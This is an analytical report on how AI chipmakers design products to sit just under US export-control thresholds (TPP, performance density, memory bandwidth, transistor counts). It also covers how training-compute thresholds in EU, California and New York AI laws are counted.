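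A discount for American buyers fits the rule's aim of protecting US supply, so it wouldn't be gaming by itself. Steering those buyers toward the older H200 would be gaming, because H200 sales add to the export allowance and sales of newer, faster chips don't. Exporters must certify that production for China won't take factory capacity from chips for American users, but that condition doesn't cover extra H200s made for the American market.

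Past sales weaken this incentive because the count starts at launch, and Nvidia can't change how many H200s it had already sold by January 2026. Holland and colleagues recommend this kind of fixed denominator. As American customers move to newer chips, the H200's cap will approach a fixed total. The incentive is strongest for a recent chip with most of its American sales still to come.

"End use in the United States" could also include chips that foreign customers use remotely. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out in May 2026 that Chinese companies could legally rent chips even in American data centers. A chip rented this way would give a Chinese customer computing power, and it would presumably also count as an American shipment, which would raise the amount that its maker could export to China.

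The bureau does more to check these numbers than European regulators did to check fuel ratings. An independent American laboratory must test every shipment before export and chooses the sample itself, so a maker can't prepare special chips for the test as carmakers prepared special cars. Exporters must also show that military users won't get access to the chips, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) argues that this is very difficult to verify inside China, partly because buyers can redirect chips after import.

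The January policy appears to be still in force, since Morrison Foerster does not list its repeal among the November rule's changes. Officials can refuse a license even if a chip meets every condition, so a maker that designs a chip to fit just under the limits takes a bigger risk than Nvidia took with the A800, which it could sell without a license.

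## Limits per square millimeter of chip

A cap on the speed of each chip or data center limits a total. The October 2023 chip rule also limits a ratio called performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its silicon area. This limit is the closest AI counterpart to the footprint standard because it allows a larger chip to compute faster.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted the density limit to stop buyers from using several smaller chips in place of a restricted one. Four quarter-size H100s, for example, would have a TPP of 3,958 each, so a cap of 4,800 alone would not restrict any of them. But each quarter has a quarter of the area, so it is as dense as the whole chip and still needs a license. Only pieces with a TPP below 1,600 avoid the license requirement, so the density limit raised the number needed to match an H100 from four to ten.

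### What counts as area

BIS divides TPP by the "applicable die area", the total area of a chip's logic dies (the parts that do the computing) that have non-planar transistors. These transistors rise from the silicon in thin fins instead of lying flat, and CSET says chips that have them are typically made with a process of 16 nanometers or finer. A smaller number means a newer process that fits more transistors into the same space. CSET reports that a Commerce Department official clarified in a November 2023 briefing that the whole die counts, including its caches, the small, fast memories built into a processor. Separate stacks of memory in the same package don't count.

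These exclusions prevent a designer from lowering a chip's density by mounting more memory beside the processor or by adding a large die made on an old process with flat transistors. But silicon on the main die counts whether or not its circuits do anything. A 16-nanometer logic die also counts as much per square millimeter as a 5-nanometer one, although it costs far less to make.

### The staircase

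The density limit gets stricter as TPP rises. For data center chips, these are the combinations that a maker could sell to China under the 2023 rule without a license or advance notice:

| TPP | Density must be below | Area needed at the low end of the range | Area needed at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | No limit | None | None |
| 1,600 to just under 2,400 | 3.2 | 500 mm² | 750 mm² |
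| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 | 1,500 mm² | 3,000 mm² |
| 4,800 or more | License needed at any density | – | – |

The density a chip can have without being controlled falls in steps as its TPP rises. Dividing TPP by the density limit gives the silicon area a chip needs to stay uncontrolled. Just below a TPP of 2,400, the limit is 3.2, so a chip needs about 2,400 ÷ 3.2 = 750 square millimeters. At 2,400 the limit halves to 1.6, and the chip needs more than 2,400 ÷ 1.6 = 1,500. Reaching the threshold therefore doubles the required area, which makes it a notch like the weight thresholds in Japan's fuel standard.

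Between 750 and 1,500 square millimeters, extra area doesn't raise the TPP limit. Manufacturing makes it hard to get past this range, because the machines that print advanced chips expose at most 26 by 33 millimeters (858 square millimeters) at a time, so a bigger chip needs more than one die. The H100's die measures 814 square millimeters. Two of them in one package would total 1,628 square millimeters and allow a TPP of 2,605, so the maker would double its silicon to raise the limit by 9%.

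Chips just below the stepped limits faced a lighter control. If a data center chip's TPP was below 4,800 and its density below 5.92, the maker could notify BIS 25 days before exporting it to China, and officials could then object.

The tiered density limits apply only to chips "designed or marketed" for data centers. A gaming chip with a TPP below 4,800 is exempt at any density, so its maker gains a lot from that classification, much as a carmaker does from having a vehicle classified as a light truck. According to CSET, officials check for data center features, such as a socket for fast connections, and review the maker's press releases and data sheets. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card was fast enough to require notice, and CSET notes that Nvidia made a slower version, the 4090D, by disabling parts of the chip.

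### Nvidia's three chips

A week after the government announced the rule, *Wafer Wars* (Patel, Xie and colleagues, 2023) concluded that Nvidia could not get around the density limit, even with an entirely new design. It predicted that a compliant chip would have to go back to something like the V100, which Nvidia released in 2017, and said that adding blank silicon would not help because the rule accounted for it. Sixteen days later, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported that Nvidia already had samples of three compliant chips, the H20, L20 and L2.

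All three are slowed-down versions of existing chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The tale of Nvidia's HGX H20*, which identifies the die in each. It lists the H20's speed as 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and 296 × 8 gives a TPP of 2,368. Commonly reported speeds for the L20 and L2 are 239 trillion and 193 trillion. Dividing by the commonly reported die areas gives the densities:

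| Chip | Die and its area | TPP | Density | Limit that binds | Distance below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | GH100, 814 mm² | 2,368 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 | 1.3% |
| L20 | AD102, 609 mm² | 1,912 | 3.1 | Density of 3.2 | 1.9% |
| L2 | AD104, 295 mm² | 1,544 | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 | 3.5% |

The H20 is under the density limit, but another 32 points of TPP would take it to the notch. Of the three chips, the density limit holds back only the L20, whose die allows a TPP of 1,949 at a density of 3.2. The L2's die is far smaller than the 500 square millimeters it would need to pass a TPP of 1,600 without breaching the density limit, so Nvidia kept its TPP below 1,600, where density doesn't matter.

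The forecast was nearly right about peak speed. The V100, from 2017, has a TPP of about 2,000 on a die of 815 square millimeters, and the H20's peak speed is only 18% higher on a die of the same size. But the forecast was wrong that no such chip would be worth building, because a chip's usefulness depends on more than peak speed. Its claim about blank silicon was also too strong, since the rule counts the entire area of a modern logic die.

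Three chips this close to three different limits look like bunching, but they are too few for the method Ito and Sallee used in Japan. CSET has classified more than 900 AI chip products, which might be enough to attempt a count. Other chipmakers responded too. AMD produced the MI308 for the Chinese market, and CSET reports that Intel made China-specific versions of three of its chips by the same methods, although the 2022 rule may have prompted some of these.

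Chips also offer more direct evidence than cars do. Ito and Sallee had to infer what each Japanese car would have weighed without the rule. The H100 shows what the H20 would have been, because the two share a die and Nvidia sold the faster H100 in countries where it could. Although there were few designs, sales were large. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese firms had ordered around 700,000 H20s in 2025, at an estimated $12,000 to $14,000 each.

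### What each way of lowering density costs

The known cases all rely on disabling parts of a large die. The H20 has 15% of the H100's TPP on the same silicon. At the H100's density of 19.4, a chip could reach the H20's TPP with about 122 square millimeters, but it would need a license. The H20 falls below the density limit because all 814 square millimeters count. Some of that area is still useful, such as the cache and the connections to memory, but the disabled cores only add area to the denominator.

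Nvidia complied mostly by cutting the chip's performance, which is what BIS wanted. The rest came from idle silicon that kept the die large. On a small die, the H20 would have had to stay below a TPP of 1,600, so the large die allowed it 48% more speed.

Disabling cores requires no new die. The main cost to the maker is the extra money it could have made by selling the same die as an H100. That cost disappears if defective cores already prevent the die from being sold as an H100. Tom's Hardware says Nvidia probably had enough defective dies to supply more H20s.

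Chipmakers could respond by adding blank silicon to a new die, though no known chip does this. For dies between 500 and 750 square millimeters, each extra square millimeter allows 3.2 more points of TPP. H20 buyers paid about $5 a point ($12,000 for a TPP of 2,368), so the implicit subsidy is at most about $16 per square millimeter. The true figure is lower, because buyers were also paying for the H20's memory and software. But the silicon costs only about 24 cents per square millimeter, assuming a standard wafer of about 70,700 square millimeters and a price of $17,000, a common estimate for a 5-nanometer process. Defects and waste at the wafer's edge might double that. Enlarging the L20's die to almost 750 square millimeters would then cost about $70 per chip and allow 23% more speed.

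Nvidia probably reused existing dies because a new one costs at least tens of millions of dollars to design and takes a year or more. The design cost would be a small part of the price if spread over a million chips, but the delay is a bigger problem because the rules can change in the meantime. In mid-April 2025, 17 months after the rule took effect, the government banned H20 sales to China even though the chip was within the limits. A new die designed to fit the rule's stepped limits could have reached the market at about the same time. Nvidia wrote down $4.5 billion of inventory and purchase commitments, and AMD wrote off $800 million for the MI308. The government later said it would license both chips.

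Extra cache would be a better filler than blank silicon. It costs about the same per square millimeter and adds nothing to TPP, but it makes the chip faster in use because the processor accesses slower memory less often. Chipmakers would then have an incentive to add a feature that improves AI performance, which the rule is meant to limit.

A designer could also lower density by using an older manufacturing process, which needs more area for the same speed. The V100, made on a 12-nanometer process, has a density of about 2.5 and complies without changes. Older silicon is cheaper to make, but the chip uses more electricity for each operation, so the buyer pays more to run it. This isn't gaming, because BIS wanted to leave Chinese buyers with less efficient chips.

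The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 policy on license applications for China has no density limit. It covers the H200, which is as dense as the H100. Density still helps determine whether a chip needs a license, but it is no longer a reason to refuse one.

### Density for memory stacks

AI chips usually carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory dies stacked on top of one another beside the processor. These stacks don't count toward a chip's area, but a December 2024 BIS rule gave them their own density limit. The rule controls stacks with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter of stack area. A typical HBM3 stack delivers 819 gigabytes per second from 110 square millimeters, or 7.4 per square millimeter. At that bandwidth, it would need to cover about 410 square millimeters to comply.

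If the memory stack comes in a package, the package's area counts instead of the stack's, so a maker could lower the score by using a larger package without adding silicon. But the stacks have to sit close to the processor, and far fewer would fit there in packages four times as large. Selling the memory already attached to a processor was easier, since the limit doesn't apply to a package whose main function is processing. The H20, for example, came with 96 gigabytes of HBM.

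### Counting transistors

Foundries can't reliably check a design file against the density limit, and a contract may prevent them from analyzing the file at all. In 2023, BIS therefore gave foundries a rougher test. If a design had more than 50 billion transistors and used HBM, the foundry had to investigate before making it.

As with the 2022 limits on speed and links, requiring both features created a gap, because a chip that lacked either one raised no warning. CSET notes that very few general-purpose processors use HBM, although some are now fast enough to need a license. Nvidia's L4 is another example. Patel and colleagues note that the 2023 rule restricted it for its density, but it has only about 36 billion transistors and no HBM.

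BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) acknowledged that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed the export limits. It also described how a customer could get around the transistor test by ordering a die just under 50 billion transistors and having a different company package it into a product that exceeds the limits.

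The 2025 rule reversed the burden of proof. It presumes that any logic chip made on a process of 16 or 14 nanometers or finer is a restricted data center chip. A foundry or packaging company can overcome this presumption in three ways:

- The designer is on a list of companies approved by the US government, or is "authorized", which at first meant that it had its headquarters in Taiwan or certain friendly countries and agreed to report information about its chips.
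- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved packaging company gives the same attestation.

For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029, which leaves room for ordinary processors to grow. BIS chose these tests because companies in the supply chain can check them. A foundry knows which process it used, and it can confirm the transistor count with the packager. The count covers the whole package, so splitting a design into several dies doesn't avoid the limit.

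The rule calculates a chip's transistor count by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimeter, rather than counting the transistors on the chip. For any one process, the transistor limit is therefore an area limit. A 5-nanometer process can fit roughly 140 million transistors into a square millimeter, and at that density 30 billion transistors correspond to 214 square millimeters.

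This reverses the incentive to add area. A chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 needs 500 to 750 square millimeters of silicon to escape the density limit, and on that process this area counts as 70 to 105 billion transistors. A designer who adds blank silicon to lower the density therefore triggers the presumption. But Nvidia, AMD and Intel, the companies known to have designed chips for China around the limits, are all on the original approved list of 33 designers. They can attest to TPP and density themselves, so only the density rule constrains them.

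The transistor test can also miss a restricted chip. A chip of 214 square millimeters with the H100's density would have a TPP of about 4,200 and need a license, but it would pass the test, even though BIS considers a package below the limit very unlikely to be an advanced AI chip. If a customer lied about the chip's performance, the foundry could not tell from the transistor count.

Later changes affect who can use these exemptions. BIS (2026) moved the deadline for designers in friendly countries to apply for approval from April 13, 2026 to December 31. The November 2026 rule then reduced the ways to overcome the presumption for designers in places where advanced chips need a license. According to Morrison Foerster, this change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorized, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent company is based. For these companies, a low transistor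 count may no longer be enough to overcome the presumption.

*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in South Korea's Electronic Times, describes a sharp cut to the route through approved packaging companies. The cut is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting advanced chips through shell companies in third countries. The route had let chipmakers quickly handle orders from designers in those countries, so the cut also affects Samsung's foundry business and Korean packaging companies.

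## What chip designers improved when computing speed was capped

TPP and performance density both measure arithmetic, not how fast a chip can fetch numbers from its memory. The 2022 and 2023 rules set no limit on memory speed for finished AI chips, so designers were free to improve it. For some uses, memory speed matters more than arithmetic speed.

### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Running a trained model to answer a user is called inference, and it has two phases. In the first, prefill, the chip processes all the tokens of the prompt together. It loads each part of the model once and applies it to every token, so it does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it loads, and computing speed limits how fast it can go. In the second, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. For each new token,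 the chip loads the whole model again, along with stored results for all the earlier tokens, so memory bandwidth is the limit.

Take a hypothetical model of 70 billion numbers, each stored in 8 bits, which fills 70 gigabytes. Processing one token takes about 140 billion operations, a multiplication and an addition for each number in the model. This is how long an H100 and an H20 would take to answer one user if each ran at its peak speed and the stored results took no time to load:

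| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second (8-bit) | 1,979 trillion | 296 trillion |
| Memory bandwidth | 3,350 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s |
| Time to read a 2,000-token prompt | 0.14 seconds | 0.95 seconds |
| Time to write a 500-token answer | 10.4 seconds | 8.8 seconds |
| Total | 10.6 seconds | 9.7 seconds |

For each token it writes, the H100 spends 21 milliseconds loading the model and 0.07 milliseconds on arithmetic. The H20 does the arithmetic almost seven times more slowly, in half a millisecond, but loads the model in 17.5 milliseconds, so it writes 57 tokens a second to the H100's 48. The H20 falls behind only when the prompt is more than about eight times as long as the answer, as when a user wants a one-paragraph summary of a long report.

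Operators usually serve many users at once, because loading the model once can produce a token for each of them. The amount of arithmetic then grows with the number of users, but the time to load the model doesn't. In this example, the H100 catches up with the H20 at about 44 simultaneous answers. The real number could be higher, because each user's stored results add to the memory traffic, or lower, because chips rarely reach their peak arithmetic speed.

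*SPAD* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) simulated an H100 running a model with 176 billion parameters. Prefill took 17% longer with 40% less memory bandwidth. Decode took only about 2% longer with nearly a fifth fewer cores, and 22% longer with half the computing power. The decode runs served 64 requests at a time, so an H20, which has 15% of the H100's computing power, would probably lose some of its advantage under that load.

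Designers would have a reason to make chips with less computing speed even without export controls. Zhang and colleagues propose separate chips for reading the prompt and for writing the answer, which is called decode. In their simulations, the decode chip keeps 97% of the H100's decode performance and needs 28% less power. Some operators already run the two phases on different machines, so a Chinese company could use H20s for writing and save its faster chips for reading.

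### The best chip the rules allow

Ning and Wentzlaff (2025), in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, asked how good a legal chip could be at inference. They identified the design features that the rules limit through TPP, performance density and the speed of links to other devices, then searched the range of compliant designs for the best ones. These processed prompts 4% faster than a chip that the rules restrict, and generated answers 27% faster.

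The difference between the two gains is expected if the rules capped the feature that governs reading (prefill) but not the one that governs writing. It is more surprising that prefill improved at all. Peak speed doesn't measure how well a chip keeps its processors busy, so a designer can gain a little by using a capped speed more fully. Nobody has built these optimized designs, so the 4% and 27% show how much improvement the rules allow, not how much chipmakers have achieved.

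The existing rules also make chips more expensive to manufacture, according to Ning (2025) in *Designing Computer Systems under Sanctions and Sustainability*, a talk summary. Engineers normally keep dies small because area drives manufacturing cost, but a density limit encourages larger dies.

A chip with the H20's TPP needs about 740 square millimeters to stay under the density limit, compared with 122 at the H100's density. At the earlier price of 24 cents per square millimeter, the silicon costs roughly $178 instead of $29. If there is one defect for every 1,000 square millimeters, 48% of the large dies and 89% of the small ones have no defects, so a defect-free die costs about $370 instead of $33. That is eleven times as much, but only about 3% of the $12,000 that buyers paid for an H20. The maker can also reduce this cost by disabling the defective parts of a die and selling it anyway.

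The larger drawback of making the H20 is probably the factory capacity it takes up. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued in April 2025 that Nvidia could sell every chip it made, so each H20 took a production slot from a faster chip for an American or allied buyer.

A big die also has room for more memory. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* and other work have found that memory has lagged behind arithmetic, and geometry is part of the reason.

 

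*RPU* (2026), a proposal for a new inference chip, explains that memory bandwidth grows with a die's perimeter, not its area, because memory stacks connect along the edge. A square die of 122 square millimeters has 44 millimeters of edge, and one of 740 has 109. The density limit therefore steers designers toward the larger die, which has two and a half times as much room for memory connections. Four square dies of 185 square millimeters would count as the same total area and have twice the edge of the larger die, though links between them would use some of it.

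### The H20 in use

Patel and colleagues estimated in November 2023, before mass production began, that one of Nvidia's new chips for China was more than 20% faster than the H100 at inference. Its memory bandwidth is 19% higher than the H100's, so the estimate probably applies when the chip serves few users at a time. Nvidia's H200 shows the effect of memory more clearly. According to IFP, it has the same logic die as the H100 and is better at inference only because it has six newer memory stacks instead of five older ones.

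This may not have defeated the rule, because the rule was aimed at training and the H20 is slow at that. But developers now also use inference to improve models. They use models to write training data, and in reinforcement learning a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. IFP argues that the controls date from a time when inference mattered much less to frontier development.

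The gap may also have been deliberate. A comment on ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, suggests that selling inference chips to China denies Chinese chipmakers revenue they would spend on developing training chips. If officials reasoned this way, they meant to allow the H20, and making it wasn't gaming the rule. But the comment is a guess at their motives, and it doesn't fit well with the later license requirement.

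Chinese developers seem to have trained models on H20s. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) examines the code that the Chinese technology company Tencent released with its Hunyuan-Large model in November 2024. According to the accompanying notes, Tencent used H20s. IFP points out that the instructions in those files cover only fine-tuning, the adjustment of a model after its main training, so the evidence that Tencent used H20s for the main training is weaker.

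IFP also estimated that the main run, at a reported 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would take a cluster of 2,700 H20s between four and nine months, depending on how much of its peak speed the cluster achieved. The same number of H100s would need about a seventh of that time. Nobody can say how common such training is, because there is no usable sign of the hardware behind more than 40% of models, according to Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*.

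Gupta and colleagues conclude that limits on hardware fail because software keeps improving. Tencent used 16-bit numbers, split the model across many chips, and chose a design that activates only part of the model for each token. The H20 also helped because it has 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 on a common version of the H100, and a chip that holds more of the model exchanges less data with other chips.

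But better software also helps developers with fast chips, so it doesn't remove the disadvantage of having slow chips or few of them. IFP quotes the chief executive of DeepSeek, who said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". IFP estimates that if the United States banned all AI chip exports to China in 2026 and nobody smuggled any, it would gain 31 times as much AI computing power as China that year. Allowing sales of the B30A, a newer Nvidia chip proposed for China, would cut the ratio to less than four. IFP campaigns for tighter controls, and assuming no smuggling makes them look more effective, but even a much smaller ratio would put Chinese developers at a serious disadvantage.

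A legal chip like the H20 can generate answers as fast as a banned one, even while China as a whole has far less capacity for training. The Institute for Security and Technology makes a similar distinction about the H200, saying that its sale helps Chinese firms make up for their lack of computing power in the short term but doesn't appear to have changed China's push to replace American chips.

### A license for memory speed

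On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth, or a combination of the two, according to a securities filing by NVIDIA (2025). It also applied to sales to companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries. Fortune (2025) reported that the same controls covered AMD's MI308. The government had now limited memory bandwidth, which designers had been free to improve, though it did so through a notice to a company rather than a published formula.

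The government said it was concerned that the chips could end up in a supercomputer. The export rules also use a normalized metric to define a supercomputer, as a system that performs at least 200 thousand trillion 32-bit operations per second within 41,600 cubic feet. About 2,700 H20s reach that speed, and IFP estimates that they would fill about 15,300 cubic feet in a standard layout. An operator could lawfully avoid the definition by spreading the racks over nearly three times that space, though this would require longer cables. IFP doubts that buyers do this, because large dense clusters work better.

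Nvidia's next chip for China, the RTX 6000D, appears to fall just under an export limit on memory bandwidth. Tom's Hardware reports that the chip uses GDDR, the ordinary memory in graphics cards, and has a bandwidth of around 1,398 gigabytes per second, against a limit of 1,400. It also relayed a Reuters report that the bandwidth was just under the threshold. The evidence is good but incomplete, because Nvidia has not published full specifications and an earlier Tom's Hardware report put the figure at 1,100. The 1,400 limit is also much lower than the H20's 4,000, the only benchmark in Nvidia's filing, so either officials set a stricter limit than the filing describes or the press reports are wrong.

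If the reports are right, the 6000D is only 0.14% below the bandwidth limit, closer than any of Nvidia's 2023 chips came to their limits. Designing to the limit still gave the government much of what it wanted, because with 35% of the H20's bandwidth, the 6000D would take 25 seconds to write the 500-token answer in the earlier example, compared with 8.8 seconds for the H20. Choosing a value just below a limit on the harmful feature itself is ordinary compliance, but it becomes gaming when the maker can recover the lost performance through something the limit doesn't count.

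The 6000D sold poorly, but the limit is only one possible reason. Buyers could get the RTX 5090, a gaming card that performs better, on the grey market for about half the price, and Beijing told China's largest technology companies not to buy Nvidia's chips. *Second best not good enough, says China* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Chinese customs also barred the RTX 5090 D v2, a gaming card with reduced memory and computing speed that Nvidia had made only for China. A chipmaker that designs a chip to meet an American limit now also risks having China block it.

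The government later eased its restrictions on the H20, but memory bandwidth remains one of the two ceilings in the January 2026 license policy.

Before the April notice became public, IFP had proposed two ways to control memory. The first was to restrict any data center chip packaged with high-bandwidth memory that already needs a license when sold separately. The second was to add memory bandwidth as a third metric alongside TPP and density. The RTX 6000D shows why the second is harder to get around. It has no high-bandwidth memory, so the first proposal would not have covered it however fast its memory was, and designers could have kept adding ordinary memory. The second would have limited bandwidth for any type of memory.

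### Regulating the design instead of the peak speed

Ning and Wentzlaff would go further and base the limits on a chip's architecture, meaning how much of each component it has and how the components connect. They argue that peak speed predicts performance poorly. Two chips with the same TPP can run a language model at very different speeds, because one may have far more memory bandwidth or a better arrangement of cache. Adding limits on architecture to the existing metrics narrowed the range of possible performance by a factor of up to 42.4. For example, if the time to write a token could vary by 42 milliseconds under a TPP limit alone, the best combined metric would narrow that range to about one millisecond.

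The figure of 42.4 is the best case, and it has the weakness Goodhart described. It measures how well a metric predicts performance across designs the researchers generated, before any chipmaker had tried to score well on that metric while keeping its chips fast.

An architectural rule could also replace the test of whether a maker "designed or marketed" a chip for data centers. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* compares two Nvidia products with a TPP of about 1,900. Nvidia could not ship the L4, a data center card, to China, but it could ship the RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card, without restriction. With a server cooler, however, the 4070 Ti would count as a data center product. Ning and Wentzlaff suggest specifying gaming chips whose architecture makes them inherently weak at AI, so that a chip's classification would not depend on its cooler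 or marketing.

*Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), takes the opposite view and recommends keeping the distinction between data center and consumer chips for now. IAPS says that technical definitions that chip designers cannot game are very difficult to write, and that nobody has proposed an adequate one. One advantage of a vague test is that designers can't build a chip to fall just below a threshold that officials haven't set.

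Designers could respond to architectural limits by changing the kind of memory. Some chips keep the whole model in SRAM, the fast memory built into the processor itself. Groq's chip reads its SRAM at up to 80,000 gigabytes per second, according to Zhang and colleagues, which is 24 times the H100's bandwidth. A limit that counted only memory outside the processor would miss this. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* describes a similar gap in forecasting, where data on high-bandwidth memory reveal very little about SRAM-based chips. But SRAM takes up so much silicon that a model with 70 billion parameters needs hundreds of Groq processors, or four of the dinner-plate-sized chips that Cerebras makes, as *RPU* notes. The density limit partly offsets this drawback by rewarding the extra area.

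Designers might also abandon the usual chip layout. SemiAnalysis predicted in 2023 that the controls could push China toward chips that compute inside memory or use analog signals, though at the time it saw no promise in either for language models.

If a rule restricted only chips with both fast arithmetic and fast memory, an operator could avoid it by splitting the work between two kinds of chip. Chips with fast arithmetic and cheap memory would read prompts, chips with fast memory and little arithmetic capacity would write answers, and neither kind would need a license. Simulations by Zhang and colleagues suggest that the operator would lose little. Their chip for reading prompts does so 8% faster than an H100 at 52% lower hardware cost, and using both kinds of chip cuts the cost of a whole cluster by 19% to 41%. The 2022 rule had the same flaw because it restricted only chips with both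 high speed and fast links.

A rule that restricted chips with either feature would close this gap, but it would also cover products that the government has tried not to restrict, such as high-end gaming cards. Like the prefill chip, these cards combine high computing speed with GDDR memory.

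## Limits on training compute, counted in FLOP

Chip rules apply to hardware before anyone uses it, whereas AI model laws in the European Union, California and New York set thresholds for the FLOP used in training. A developer whose model crosses a threshold may take on extra duties.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. Its provider, usually the company that develops the model and puts it on the European market, must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Ten thousand H100 chips running at half their peak speed would reach this threshold in about 23 days. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP. A model above it that generates language, images or video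 normally counts as general-purpose, and its provider has lighter duties. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold appears to still be in force. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The law that amended the Act in May 2026 dealt with problems such as missing technical standards and the setup of national authorities, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

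California's threshold is ten times higher. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its first version covered models that both exceeded 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), lawmakers dropped the cost test and adopted California's approach. Both states impose their strictest requirements only on companies with large revenues.

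### What goes into the total

A language model's training compute is roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European line. A provider can also multiply the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and average utilization.

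After pretraining, the long first run on a huge body of text, developers fine-tune the model on narrower data, often including text that other models wrote (synthetic data). The Commission counts the compute used for nearly everything that improves the model, including generating the rejected samples if a developer generates 100 and trains on the best ten. California counts the compute for the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

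This is how the two definitions treat a hypothetical project:

| Step | FLOP | Counts in the EU? | Named in California's definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data | 2 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Yes |
| Training a larger model to learn from | 4 × 10²⁵ | No | No |
| Training a model that scores answers | 2 × 10²³ | No | No |
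| Failed experiments | 3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Safety tests | 10²³ | No | No |

The developer uses 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but its total under the European rules is 1.05 × 10²⁵, which is 5% over the threshold. It can easily get back under the threshold by publishing its synthetic data. The Commission doesn't count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. Publishing would reduce the total to 8.5 × 10²⁴ without changing the model, though rivals could then use the data too.

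The Commission counts every operation equally, regardless of how many bits its numbers use. Training with shorter number formats therefore doesn't lower a model's FLOP count, so the FLOP threshold doesn't reward short formats the way TPP does.

The count is also imprecise. Providers only have to estimate it to within 30%, in their own best judgment, so a model reported at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have used 1.17 × 10²⁵. Developers can't target a FLOP threshold as closely as Nvidia targeted the TPP limit with the H20, and regulators couldn't verify such a close match.

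### Why regulators chose compute

Regulators care about what a model can do, but the Commission judged that it could not list every capability that matters. Training compute combines model size and the amount of training data into one number that a provider can estimate fairly easily.

A developer can also estimate training compute before there is a model to benchmark. It has to reserve chips before a large run, so the Commission expects an estimate before pretraining starts and a notice within two weeks of when the developer can foresee crossing the threshold.

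Compute also loosely predicts capability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, has estimated undisclosed training compute by working backward from benchmark scores. On models whose compute was known, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is close enough to distinguish a model trained with 10²³ FLOP from one trained with 10²⁵, but not to rank two models near the same threshold.

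### A total is not a ratio

The FLOP thresholds apply to total training compute, so they have no denominator to inflate, and extra computation can only bring a developer closer to them. Under a limit on capability or risk *per* FLOP, a developer could lower the ratio by adding computation that raised neither.

Suppose a regulator scored models from 0 to 100 on a test of dangerous capabilities and allowed at most 20 points per 10²⁵ FLOP:

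| Model | FLOP | Score | Points per 10²⁵ FLOP | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10²⁴ | 5 | 50 | Fails |
| Medium | 2 × 10²⁵ | 60 | 30 | Fails |
| Medium, with wasted training | 3 × 10²⁵ | 60 | 20 | Passes |
| Giant | 10²⁶ | 90 | 9 | Passes |

The nearly harmless model fails the rule, while the most dangerous one passes. The medium model passes after another 10²⁵ FLOP of training on text it has already learned, which takes about 5.6 million H100-hours, or $11 million at $2 an hour. Like the steel bolted onto the hypothetical machine, the wasted training only increases the denominator. The limit would also penalize efficient training, since a developer that gets the same capability from fewer FLOP has a worse ratio.

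Capability per FLOP could still be a useful warning sign. An unusually high value might mean that a model learned from a larger one or that its developer found a better method. The ratio would stop being informative if compliance depended on it.

### The one-third rule

One European rule does use a ratio of two FLOP counts. Under the Commission's indicative test, a company that trains an existing model further becomes a provider itself if the additional training uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

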